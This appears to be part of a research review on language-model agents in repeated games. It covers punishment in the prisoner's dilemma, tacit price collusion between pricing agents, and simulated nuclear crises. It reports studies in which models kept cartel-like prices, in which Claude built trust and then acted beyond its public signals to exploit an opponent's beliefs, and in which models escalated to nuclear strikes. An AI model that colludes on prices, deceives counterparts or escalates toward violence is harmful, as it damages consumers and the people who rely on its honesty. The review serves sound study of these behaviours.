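A model that punishes others may fail to recognise when it is being punished for its own defections. Tirapongprasert and colleagues found this when their 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model played against tit-for-tat. As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly mistook its opponent for one that always defects. The average probability it assigned to tit-for-tat fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.43 in the last ten, while its inclination to defect rose from 0.55 to 0.73.

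Written reasoning made this worse. The model gave the best move an average probability of 0.71 before reasoning and 0.35 afterwards. In 94.6% of the rounds where it ended with the wrong identification, it had reached the right one earlier.

The model sometimes couldn't tell whether its rival was playing tit-for-tat or always defecting, because the prompt showed only the last ten rounds and the two strategies look the same if all ten were mutual defections. It could have found out by cooperating for two rounds, since tit-for-tat would have returned to cooperation in the second. With a 70% chance of continuation, this test yields an expected 7 points if the rival plays tit-for-tat and about 1.6 if it always defects, compared with 3.3 for continuing to defect. Testing therefore has the higher expected score when the probability of tit-for-tat exceeds about 32%.

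One of Gemini's written reasons in the tournaments contains the same error. After three rounds against a generous version of tit-for-tat, which defects only in reply to a defection, Gemini noted that the opponent had defected twice and seemed "likely to defect as well". The opponent could have defected twice only if Gemini had defected in each of the first two rounds. This is shallow opponent modelling, because Gemini mistook a response to its own moves for a fixed habit of the opponent.

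### Results that a simple rule would reproduce

Tit-for-tat, grim trigger or a slightly more forgiving version of either would reproduce nearly all the findings about how models respond to a defection, and following these strategies doesn't require predicting the opponent's moves. The findings include GPT-4's refusal to forgive, the differences in forgiveness between model families, and the sustained cooperation in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's matches.

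These rules would not reproduce the behaviour of Gemini 2.5 Flash when matches became very short, or of Gemini 3 Pro in the last round. Both models responded to the loss of future rounds, which tit-for-tat ignores. Either a forecast of retaliation or a learned rule to cooperate in long games and defect at the end would explain this well. Teo's results with the much weaker Qwen 2.5 models show that a model can have part of such a rule without the reasoning behind it. These models contributed more to a shared fund when the game had no fixed end than when it did, but did not contribute less in the last round.

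Another way to weaken punishment is to delay it. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) had pairs of identical agents play a 60-second prisoner's dilemma in which they could change their move every second. Each change took effect after a delay of up to 20 seconds, which the prompt disclosed. With both GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, mutual cooperation was highest without a delay, fell sharply at 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20.

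We would expect the first part of this pattern if the agents feared retaliation, since a slower reply makes defection more profitable. But at least one agent seems to have misread the delay. It had defected without being punished, inferred from this that its partner was patient, and defected again, when the punishment may still have been coming.

Nishimoto and colleagues reproduced the whole pattern with a simple program that plays tit-for-tat 80% or 90% of the time and otherwise defects with a probability proportional to the delay. This shows that the later recovery needs no sophisticated reasoning, because long delays also slow the cycles of defection and counter-defection. The program does not explain why delay leads the models to defect in the first place, since the researchers built that tendency in. Their prompt asked the agents to predict what would happen if they cooperated and if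 they defected. Scoring those predictions would settle the question, but the researchers analysed the agents' moves instead.

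## Fear of price wars and punishment of price cuts between pricing agents

Two firms that both charge high prices are in much the same position as two cooperating players in the prisoner's dilemma. Either could earn more for a while by undercutting the other, but whether that is profitable overall depends on how the other responds. Economists call it tacit collusion when firms keep prices high without any agreement because each would punish a price cut by the other. Language model agents can also set prices, and many mention price wars in their written plans, so researchers can compare what an agent writes about retaliation with what it does when a rival cuts its price.

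### The pricing game

Most of these experiments use versions of the same simulated market. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. In each period both set a price at the same time, and each then sees both prices and its own sales. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

and earns (p₁ − 1)q₁. The 1 at the end of the denominator represents customers who buy nothing. The agents never see this formula, so they have to learn from their sales how customers react.

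In the one-period Nash equilibrium, each firm charges 1.47 and earns 0.223. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.93 and earn 0.337 from each, about 50% more. But if one firm cuts its price to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.93, the firm that cut earns 0.412 in that period and the other earns 0.200. Researchers often report prices on an index that is 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price.

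A high index does not show that any agent expects or threatens retaliation. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran a four-firm version of the pricing game in which the monopoly price is 2.05. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite set all four prices, every firm opened at 3.00, and in 4 of 20 runs they stayed there. At that price, each firm earned less than half of what it would have earned at the Nash price. The agents called this a stable cooperative equilibrium, although they could all have earned more by charging less.

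Prices that move together do not prove retaliation. When a rival's price cut draws customers away from a firm, the firm can usually profit by winning some back with a smaller cut. A myopic agent would do this without intending to punish the rival.

### Price wars in GPT-4's plans

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents play the two-firm game for 300 periods. They prompted each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation. Each agent saw the last 100 periods and its own notes.

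The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. One repeated that profit was the goal, and the other pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Both led to prices above the Nash level, but the first led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to a monopolist's. Fish and colleagues later found prices above the Nash level with GPT-5.2 as well. However, prices depend on the model. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and also found higher prices under the first prompt, but the average price under the second was below the Nash price.

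Of the 88,419 sentences in GPT-4's plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to early periods, erased an agent's notes and gave it a plan to avoid price wars. Its next price was 0.039 higher on average. Plans about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038, so erasing the notes can't explain both results.

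This is good evidence that the agents act on what they write, but weaker evidence that they forecast retaliation, because the implanted sentences also contained pricing advice. The advice in one of them, to "avoid drastic price drops", could raise prices even if the agent had no view about how its rival would react.

Fish and colleagues also looked for rewards and punishments in the prices themselves. Under the first prompt, an agent's price was about 1 cent lower when its rival's previous price had been 10 cents lower (a coefficient of 0.103). Under the second prompt, the coefficient was only 0.022. They interpret this pattern as consistent with rewards and punishments. But in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) found a coefficient of 0.21, about twice that under Fish and colleagues' first prompt, for gpt-oss-20b agents that had no reason to punish anyone because they were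 told that only the current period's profit counted.

### Forcing a price cut in a copy of the market

Tran and Yu (October 2026) tested for punishment more directly. They saved a running market and copied it, including the agents' histories and notes. In the copy, they forced one firm to change its price for a single period, then let both versions continue with the same random numbers, so any systematic difference between them came from the forced change. This is called a forced-deviation test because it makes a firm depart from the established pattern of play.

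Suppose both firms have been charging 1.81, and in the copy one firm charges 1.63, a cut of 10%. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy but 1.81 in the original, its response is

(1.81 − 1.63) / (1.81 − 1.63) = 1 per unit of the cut.

Under the formula for sales, the firm that cuts its price earns 0.367 in that period instead of 0.328. If it then returns to 1.81 while its rival matches the cut by charging 1.63, it earns 0.230 instead of 0.328. With a discount factor of 0.95, that loss is worth 0.093, which is more than the 0.039 gained, so one period of matching is enough to make the cut unprofitable.

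A rival that maximises only its current profit would also lower its price, though by less. Its best response is about 1.62 to a price of 1.81 and about 1.54 to a price of 1.63, a fall of 0.08, or 0.43 per unit of the cut. Tran and Yu calculate this baseline for each market and count only a larger response as punishment.

They added three checks:

- Placebo agents receive the same prompt, except that only the current period's profit counts. Punishment costs money now and pays off later, so a myopic agent has no reason to punish. If the placebo responds as strongly as the ordinary agent, the response is probably not a punishment.
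- Rescaling the currency multiplies all costs and prices by ten. Every equilibrium keeps the same index, whether or not the firms collude, so a change in the index suggests that the agents follow a rule about particular numbers.
- Some agents receive instructions to punish, which shows whether the test can detect punishment when it exists. Qwen3-8B agents told to hold the monopoly price and answer any cut with one period at the Nash price responded by 1.72 per unit, and the cut lost money.

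The results for Qwen3-32B show why these checks are useful. Its average price index was 0.96, almost exactly the monopoly price, and it cut its own price by 0.51 for each unit a rival cut, slightly more than a best responder would. But its myopic placebo cut by 0.48, nearly as much, and multiplying the currency by ten lowered the index to 0.25, so the apparent cartel depended largely on the units in the prompt.

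### What prompted models wrote and what they did

GPT-5.2 was the only prompted pricing model that punished price cuts without being told to. Tran and Yu ran it at high reasoning effort in eight sessions of 100 periods, using Fish and colleagues' first prompt. Price wars or retaliation came up in 46% of its responses. After a forced 10% cut, it lowered its price by 1.01 per unit, compared with 0.37 for a best responder. One of its plans was to "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)". Like a shop's promise to match any lower price, this lets a rival that cuts win extra customers for only one period.

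The matching also depended on whether future periods counted. When the prompt said that only the current period counted, GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars in 2% of its responses and followed a cut by 0.45 per unit, close to the baseline of 0.40. The researchers then rebuilt one of the high-price sessions with the same history and plan to match cuts, changing only the stated goal. The response fell from a full match to an average of 0.40. The plan alone therefore did not explain the matching, though this check used only four forced cuts in a single session.

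This is the clearest evidence that a language model retaliates against a price cut for the sake of later profits. It is weaker evidence that GPT-5.2 keeps its own price high because it expects retaliation. The researchers chose the price cut and measured the rival's response, so the firm making the cut had no opportunity to anticipate that response. GPT-5.2 often mentioned price wars, which suggests that it considered retaliation, but nobody scored its forecasts of what a rival would do after a cut.

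Willingness to punish did not reliably produce a cartel. Only two of the eight sessions settled at cartel-like prices. Another settled so far above the monopoly price that the firms earned 39% less than at the Nash price. Average profit was 1.14 times the Nash profit, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.41. The evidence for matching is stronger, despite the small sample. The lower bound of the response is still 0.77 when each session counts as a single observation.

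Other agents mentioned price wars but did not engage in them. Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned on mentioned price wars or retaliation in about 16% of its responses, the most of any open model, but it followed a rival's price cut no more than a best responder would. gpt-oss-20b at high effort followed a 10% cut by only 0.05 per unit, so high effort alone does not explain GPT-5.2's behaviour.

Lee found a similar gap in the four-firm market, where each model used as little reasoning as its provider allowed. The table shows how often each model's notes contained the words "price war" and how often the model lowered its price after a rival newly undercut it.

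| Model | Notes with "price war" | Cut after an undercut, periods 2–30 | Cut after an undercut, periods 31–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 52.8% | 63% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.6% | 51% | 22% |
| GPT-5 nano | 4.4% | 23% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.9% | 54% | 18% |

DeepSeek wrote about price wars twelve times as often in the later periods as GPT-5 nano did over the whole run, but the two models cut their prices about equally often. These figures come from ordinary play, without forced cuts, and they include undercuts as small as one cent, which an agent may sensibly ignore.

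An agent that fears price wars might not retaliate against a price cut, because cutting its own price could start the war it wants to avoid. This is consistent with its fear, but it makes the agent easy to exploit, because a rival can undercut it and keep the extra customers.

### Being deterred and deterring others

Tran and Yu also trained small models to set prices by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that were profitable. Before training, Qwen3-0.6B typically charged about 8.60, far above the monopoly price, and earned 13% of the Nash profit. The researchers trained copies of it against three kinds of rival, then paired each trained model with itself. The table shows the first run for each kind of rival. The last column shows how much a 10% price cut changes the total profit of the firm that makes it, as a share of one period's Nash profit.

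| Rival in training | Usual price against itself | Response to a 10% cut | Effect of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model (self-play) | 1.50 | 0.00 | −8% |
| Tit-for-tat, which copies the model's last price | 2.00 | 0.00 | +39% |
| A cheater, which often undercuts | 2.00 | 1.00 | −18% |

In self-play, the model learned to charge its cost plus 0.50, whatever its rival did. That price is close to the Nash price when the product costs 1. When the researchers multiplied the currency by ten, the model still added about 0.50, although the Nash markup had risen to 4.73.

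Against tit-for-tat, the model learned to keep its price high. A myopic version, trained only on the current period's profit, undercut down to the Nash price instead, so the model learned restraint from later punishment. But when the researchers paired the model with itself, neither copy responded when the other cut its price. Tit-for-tat never cuts first, so the model had never encountered an unprovoked price cut in training.

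The model trained against tit-for-tat did not need to forecast retaliation after training. It held its price at 2.00 even against a copy that would not have punished a cut. An agent that accurately predicted the copy's response to a cut would have undercut it and earned more.

The model trained against the cheater learned to copy its rival's last price, which is tit-for-tat in prices. When two instances of this model played each other, each matched the other's forced price cut in full. They charged the same prices and earned almost the same profits as the pair trained against tit-for-tat, so only the responses to a forced cut distinguished the two pairs. In a mixed pair, the cheater-trained model punished its rival's cut, while the model trained against tit-for-tat ignored a cut by the cheater-trained model.

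This punishment was a by-product of exploiting the cheater. The cheater returned to the monopoly price after each cut, whether or not anyone responded. A model that copied the cut in the next period therefore undercut the cheater and profited immediately. A model using this copying rule also matched price rises in full.

As a deterrent, copying was weak. A firm that cuts its price by 10% from 2.00 first gains 0.395 of one period's Nash profit, then loses 0.434 in the following period, when its rival copies the cut. If the two firms keep passing the cut back and forth, the total effect is

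(0.395 − 0.434δ) / (1 − δ²),

which is negative only when the discount factor δ exceeds 0.91. Cuts of up to 5% paid even though the rival matched them, while cuts of 20% lost money. In only four of nine training runs did the copies hold a high price and make a 10% cut unprofitable.

### Why training did not discover the price war

Starting a price war was a better reply to the cheater than matching its price. This scripted rival charged the monopoly price but cut it by 10–25% in about half of all periods. If the model answered with a price at least 0.10 below both the cheater's price and the Nash price, the cheater stopped undercutting for ten periods. Each such price war cost 27% of one period's Nash profit, but over a 16-period episode, answering every cut with a war earned 15% more than never answering, while matching earned 9% more.

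No language model learned this war unaided. The training method explains why. It runs eight sessions side by side and gives each price a score, or advantage:

A = G − the average G in the group,

where G is the profit from that period onward, with later profits discounted. Prices with a positive advantage become more likely. A price that the model never tries gets no advantage. If all eight sessions choose the same price and earn the same profit, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

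A rarely tried price also has little influence. In a simple learner of this kind, the average push towards an action is its probability multiplied by its advantage. In an invented example, a model matches half the time with an advantage of 0.05, and wages a price war 3 times in 10,000 with an advantage of 1. The push is 0.025 towards matching and 0.0003 towards war, about 80 times weaker, even though the war is far more profitable.

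The real frequencies were about this low. In each of the nine runs, the model tried the war between 5 and 23 times in roughly 40,000 replies to a cut. Tran and Yu calculate that a war early in an episode would have earned about one period's Nash profit more than a match, so the reward came soon enough to be noticed. Matching was easier to find by chance because the prompt includes the rival's last price but not the war price. Larger models did not try the war more often. Four untrained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters tried it twice in 31,543 replies.

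To confirm the explanation, the researchers replaced one reply in ten with a price war and trained the model as if it had chosen the war itself. In all four runs, the model learned to wage price wars and did so in 30–58% of its own replies. It did not learn this when the forced wars still took place but the training update excluded them. Q-learning, a simpler method that tries every price at random, learned to wage price wars in 49 of 50 runs, but needed about 30 times as much experience as the language model. With a similar amount of experience, it succeeded in one of 50 runs.

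Even the forced lesson generalised poorly. In three of the four runs, the model started price wars only in circumstances like those in training, such as early in a session or after a cut from the monopoly price. At 2.00, the price where its copies settled, it matched a 10% cut once, and the cut was profitable. Only the model from the remaining run punished cuts from 2.00 with a price war.

These trained models have only 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and answered without written reasoning. A stronger model could anticipate a price war without having been through one, much as GPT-5.2 wrote rules for responding to price cuts without training on this game. The experiments therefore show what small models learn from reward alone, not the limits of what a reasoning model could work out.

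### What a one-period cut can miss

A test that forces a single price cut can make punishment look more effective than it is. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning algorithms in the two-firm game. After a forced cut, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of them. But the rival's price also fell in 960 pairs after a forced price rise. A cartel would have little reason to punish a rise, so the price falls after cuts may not be punishment either.

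Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then held each rival's strategy fixed and calculated the most profitable way to depart from the usual prices over many periods. This departure earned 17.5% more on average than continuing as before. The algorithms kept their prices high because they had stopped trying alternatives, even though more profitable ones existed.

Tran and Yu tested GPT-5.2 only against price cuts that lasted one period, so a longer campaign of undercutting might still have been profitable. The same caution applies to Q-learning algorithms, although they are much simpler than language models. A model that promptly matched every cut would make most long campaigns unprofitable too.

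### Unequal patience and mixed models

Firms in a real market may differ in their goals, data and software. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied these one at a time, using agents based on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

| Pair of agents | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one myopic agent | 10% |
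| Two myopic agents | about 0% |
| One agent with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One language model and one Q-learning algorithm that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller language model | 21% |

We would expect unequal patience and unequal data to weaken a cartel held together by retaliation. The threat of a price war can't deter a myopic agent. An agent that can't see its rival's prices may not notice a cut and so can't punish it reliably.

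But Keppo and colleagues measured prices without forcing any cuts. The 10% for a patient agent paired with a myopic one is about halfway between the result for two patient agents and the result for two myopic agents, so the myopic agent's low price might explain much of the fall, whether or not either agent considered retaliation.

Payoffs can also matter more than instructions. In Garra's experiments, a warning in the prompt reduced prices but left them above the Nash level. Simulated damages payments, which made high prices less profitable, brought prices close to the Nash level.

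Using models from different companies does not reliably prevent high prices. Lee measured profits in the four-firm market on a scale from 0 at the Nash equilibrium to 1 at the monopoly price. Mixed markets averaged 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be chance. Two Gemini and two Claude firms together reached 0.92, more than either model achieved alone. A market with one firm from each of the four companies reached only 0.02, but the reduction was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the seven mixtures tested.

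Prices stayed high in these mixed markets with little punishment of price cuts. Gemini opened and settled at the highest price, while its rivals charged a few cents less and took more of the customers. Once prices had settled, Gemini cut its own price in response to only about one in five new undercuts. It helped keep prices up but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek firms that undercut it.

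## Threats and deterrence in simulated nuclear crises

Tran and Yu did not score their pricing agents' forecasts of how a rival would react. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) collected such forecasts on every turn of a simulated nuclear crisis. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. Stronger models have since replaced all three.

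### How the crisis game works

Each turn begins with reflection, in which the model assesses the situation and judges whether its opponent means what it says. The model then forecasts the opponent's next action and rates the risk of misreading its opponent. Finally, it publicly signals what it intends to do and chooses a private action, which need not match the signal. The software passes the output of each phase to the next, and the model must explain how its action fits its forecast. Both sides act simultaneously.

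The actions come from a ladder of 30 options, adapted from one that the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. The models receive a description of each option but not its number.

| Value | Number of options | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | 8 | Concessions, from complete surrender to symbolic gestures |
| 0 | 1 | Returning all forces to their positions before the crisis |
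| 3 to 100 | 11 | Diplomatic protests, sanctions and conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | 4 | Nuclear alerts, a test explosion, threats against the opponent's forces |
| 450 to 725 | 3 | Limited nuclear strikes |
| 850 and 950 | 2 | Threats to destroy cities |
| 1000 | 1 | All-out nuclear attack |

The side that takes the higher action gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points wins the game at once. Until one side has used a nuclear weapon, threats against cities count as only 350 in this comparison. Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side holding more territory at the deadline won.

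Accidents add uncertainty. When a model chooses an action at 125 or above, the simulation has a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of raising it by one to three steps, depending on how high the risk of misreading is rated. Only the side that had the accident learns of it. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended.

Payne describes signals as a way to communicate within a turn, but according to an appendix, the opponent sees a signal only after both sides have acted. A signal therefore can't deter the opponent's move on that turn, though it can affect later moves, including through what the opponent learns about the sender's honesty.

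### Forecasts of the opponent's next action

The table compares the forecasts with what opponents did. A positive bias means that opponents escalated more than the model expected.

| Model | Average error | Bias | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

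Payne says in one passage that these errors occurred in the open-ended games and in another that they occurred across the whole tournament. The figures probably cover the whole tournament, because they are based on about 650 forecasts, or roughly two for each of its 329 turns.

GPT-5.2 tended to predict too much restraint from its opponents. It made this error more often than the other models did, but its underestimates were smaller on average (135 points, compared with 172 for Claude and 179 for Gemini). Gemini more often predicted too much aggression.

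An average error of 97 points is hard to judge because the steps of the ladder are uneven. An error that size equals the distance from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war, but is less than the single step from 850 to 950. Payne calls the models generally accurate without comparing them with a simple rule, such as predicting that the opponent will repeat its last action.

The models also faced different opponents. About 80 of GPT-5.2's roughly 280 forecasts came from the game against a copy of itself, which lasted 40 turns and never went above 125. If GPT-5.2 had forecast that game perfectly, its average error in the other games would have been about 136 points, so its overall average may make its forecasting look better than it was.

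Each model named only one action that it expected from its opponent on the current turn, so none of these forecasts were conditional. They therefore do not show whether the models foresaw retaliation.

### A forecast of restraint just before a deadline

The largest mistakes came near deadlines. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude and GPT-5.2 fought over a strategic territory. By turn 11, Claude led by 3.98 points and needed 5 to win outright. GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat earlier but had not carried it out.

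Claude took this as a sign that its opponent's resolve might be weakening. It also warned that "desperation may override those constraints" on nuclear use, but it forecast only a test explosion, worth 250 on the ladder. GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities, at 850, and won the game outright.

Claude's forecast fitted GPT-5.2's past behaviour but underweighted the deadline. Earlier in the game, GPT-5.2 could hold back and still have a chance to recover. With almost no turns left, holding back meant losing. An agent that compared GPT-5.2's payoffs from each option would have accounted for this change, but one that extrapolated from past behaviour would have missed it. The situation resembles the known last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

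Gemini made similar mistakes against GPT-5.2. On turn 19 of a 20-turn game, it predicted an all-out conventional mobilisation, but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated false alarms might hide preparations for a real strike, but still forecast another threat. GPT-5.2 instead chose a final warning before a strategic strike, which was 950 on the game's escalation scale.

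Payne concludes that Gemini saw the danger but could not integrate it into its forecast. This is plausible, but the format may also have hidden part of what the models expected, because each forecast had to name a single action. A model that gave restraint a 70% chance and a nuclear strike 30% would still, correctly, have named restraint. Asking for probabilities would show whether the models had overlooked the danger or judged it less likely than restraint.

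In both of Gemini's games, a simulated accident then turned GPT-5.2's choice into an all-out nuclear attack, raising it from 725 to 1000 in the first game and from 950 to 1000 in the second. Several notes in the paper state that GPT-5.2 "chose" all-out war, but the main text and a later note attribute both attacks to accidents. Gemini made the tournament's only deliberate choice of all-out war, in a game whose prompt warned of an imminent enemy strike.

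### How a reputation for restraint invited attack

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with and without a deadline. The table gives each model's wins against the other two models and the average value of its actions.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
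| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually said it would show restraint and then did. Its opponents learned to believe it, which made them more willing to escalate. Claude wrote that GPT-5.2's leaders "consistently back down when faced with nuclear reality" and went on to win that game. On the turn when Claude wrote this, GPT-5.2 only warned that it would answer any use of nuclear weapons with "appropriate measures", although Claude was already using them.

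GPT-5.2 started many of these games with the larger nuclear arsenal, but this did not deter its opponents because they did not expect it to use the weapons. Payne argues that GPT-5.2's credibility worked against it because it had built a reputation for restraint.

The opponents' written reasons support this explanation. The losses alone don't, because the side that takes the less aggressive action loses territory under the game's rules, so a restrained player would also lose to an aggressive opponent that ignored reputations. A direct test would give the same model the same position twice, once against an opponent with a record of restraint and once against an opponent with a record of carrying out threats.

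One comparison suggests that a reputation for acting on threats had little effect on opponents' immediate responses. GPT-5.2 made 241 explicit conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that"), and Claude made 34. Claude backed its threats with action more often, but opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 29% of its threats, compared with 27% of GPT-5.2's.

Claude built its reputation differently, matching its signal 84% of the time when its action was worth less than 200. Between 200 and 500, it went beyond its signal in 70% of cases, and above 500 in 60%. Payne interprets this as building trust while the stakes are low and exploiting it later. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a summary for general readers, quotes Claude as expecting its opponent to count on more restraint and adding that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation". This is good evidence that,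 at least once, Claude chose a move because of what its opponent believed.

The percentages are weaker evidence of a consistent plan. A signal and an action count as matching if they are within 50 points. At the bottom of the ladder, a model can therefore announce a diplomatic protest, send troops across the border and still be counted as honest, but near the top, a difference of one step counts as a mismatch. Most of the ladder is also below the high actions, so even signals chosen at random would usually be lower than those actions.

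Accidents may also have made the models look more deceptive than they were. Across the three models, about 105 actions exceeded their signals by 50 points or more. If these figures use the action that resulted after any accident rather than the one the model chose, as the paper's account of one game does, up to 46 of those actions could have been accidents.

The description of GPT-5.2 as exploiting its peaceful reputation has the same problem. In the 20-turn game, its last signal and its chosen action were both 725, and only the accident made the final action differ from the signal. Its stated reasons were that it was losing, time was short and it expected Gemini to expand its own nuclear attacks. Gemini was surprised, but GPT-5.2 may not have planned that.

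### What opponents did after nuclear threats

Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, from alerts upwards, for which the opponent's next move was known. The opponent de-escalated after 25% of them. For actions at 450 or above, the paper gives 18% in one place and 14% (4 of 28) in another. Payne's summary applies the 25% figure to the use of tactical nuclear weapons, but in the paper it covers all nuclear-level actions, including warnings.

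No model chose any of the eight concessions, though models that were losing sometimes reduced the violence. The most conciliatory option they chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 45 choices, or 6.9% of the total.

Nuclear threats were often followed by continued conflict, but these results do not measure the effect of the threats. That would require knowing how often opponents de-escalate in similar situations without a threat. If that rate were 10%, the threats would have helped. At 25% they would have made no difference, and at 40% they would have made things worse. Comparing them with the tournament's calmer turns would not be enough to measure the effect, because models may make threats mainly when an opponent is already escalating.

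The count also misses some successful deterrence. If a threat stops an opponent that was about to launch a nuclear strike, but the opponent only holds its position, the threat counts as a failure because the opponent has not de-escalated. Persuading an opponent to reverse course, which strategists call compellence, is a different and usually harder task.

Researchers could test threats the way Tran and Yu tested price cuts, by copying a game in progress and replacing the threat with a milder action in one copy.

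The accidents allow a rough version of this test with the existing data. Among turns with the same chosen action and the same accident risk, chance alone decides which actions the simulation escalates, and the opponent can't tell an accident from a deliberate choice. Comparing opponents' next moves after turns with and without accidents would show how they respond to the extra escalation, though the estimate would be imprecise with only 46 accident turns.

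Deterrence can also fail even when a model foresees retaliation. In a game against its own copy, Claude wrote that any further escalation risked catastrophe, then launched a campaign of nuclear strikes. It argued that backing down would be worse because it would show every rival in the world that pressure worked.

Much of that judgement came from the prompt. In that game's scenario, one state was told that retreat would set off challenges around the world, and the other that failing to assert itself would confirm its subordination. Weakness had severe consequences in other scenarios too. In one, the side that struck first would probably survive and dominate, and in another, "all options must be considered" to prevent the destruction of the regime.

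### Disputes over the cause of escalation

Earlier language models had also escalated in simulated conflicts, though they seldom used nuclear weapons. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a model each lead a nation for 14 turns. They tested five models from 2023 or earlier in three scenarios, with ten runs of each. They measured escalation by adding up points for each action, from −2 for a peaceful step to 60 for a nuclear strike.

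All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over time. The increases were often sudden and hard to predict. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in at most about 0.2% of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm used them in about 7%. In Payne's tournament, by contrast, at least one side reached 450 or above on the escalation ladder in 95% of games. Some of those cases may have been threats against cities, which rank above limited strikes but involve no nuclear explosion.

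The difference between the two studies does not necessarily mean that newer models are more aggressive, because the 2024 simulation had no territorial score and no winner. Rivera and colleagues also cautioned that their prompts probably affected the results, and that even their neutral scenario gave nations conflicting goals.

One suggested explanation is that models may escalate because writing on international relations is mostly about how conflicts grow. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) develops this argument. Published nuclear strategy is full of threats and demonstrations of resolve, while private discussions of the limits of those threats rarely become training data. Governments also have reason to publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. A model trained on this material could learn to treat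 escalation as normal.

That explanation is plausible but untested, and on its own it does not explain why GPT-5.2 behaved so differently from Claude and Gemini. Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly, and that the deadlines then overcame this restraint. Panda and Reddie instead describe Payne's hypothesis as an explanation of why this training makes models escalate. People outside OpenAI cannot check the hypothesis without access to the training.

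In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) think escalation may come from the rules of the games. They set up a border crisis between two nuclear powers and let language models describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. In the first version, the models set their own goals and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, one side, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war. In the third, Red also had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear war.

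This shows that models do not escalate in every nuclear crisis, but there were only a few runs of each version. Unlike in Payne's setup, the models wrote their own moves and, at first, chose their own goals. League and Dawson acknowledge they can't tell which of these two differences mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the source of the goals and the format of the moves separately.

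The leaders' personalities are another possible cause in Payne's games. One leader was cautious and worried about looking weak, while the other was unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk. Some of Gemini's statements about using its unpredictable reputation as a tool therefore repeat the role it had been given. The scoring also rewarded late gambles. In Claude's game against itself, one copy was 3.95 points behind on turn 5 and won outright on turn 7, after choosing 850 when the other chose 350. A winner that had used nuclear weapons lost some of its forces, but its victory counted as much as any other.

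Payne counters that the same prompts produced very different behaviour. Each model played both leaders and kept its characteristic style in either role. If the Cold War setting had determined the outcome, the models should have acted more like the leaders of that period, who avoided nuclear war. This is a good argument that the models differ, but the prompts and scoring may still have made all of them more aggressive than they would otherwise have been.

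The same comparison leaves the role of deadlines uncertain. The games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without, and some of them threatened national destruction. Payne acknowledges this but argues that the models' consistent behaviour across scenarios points to the deadlines as the cause. The paper also mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds that used one of the deadline scenarios without enforcing a deadline. This comes closer to isolating the effect of the deadline, but the paper gives no figures for it.

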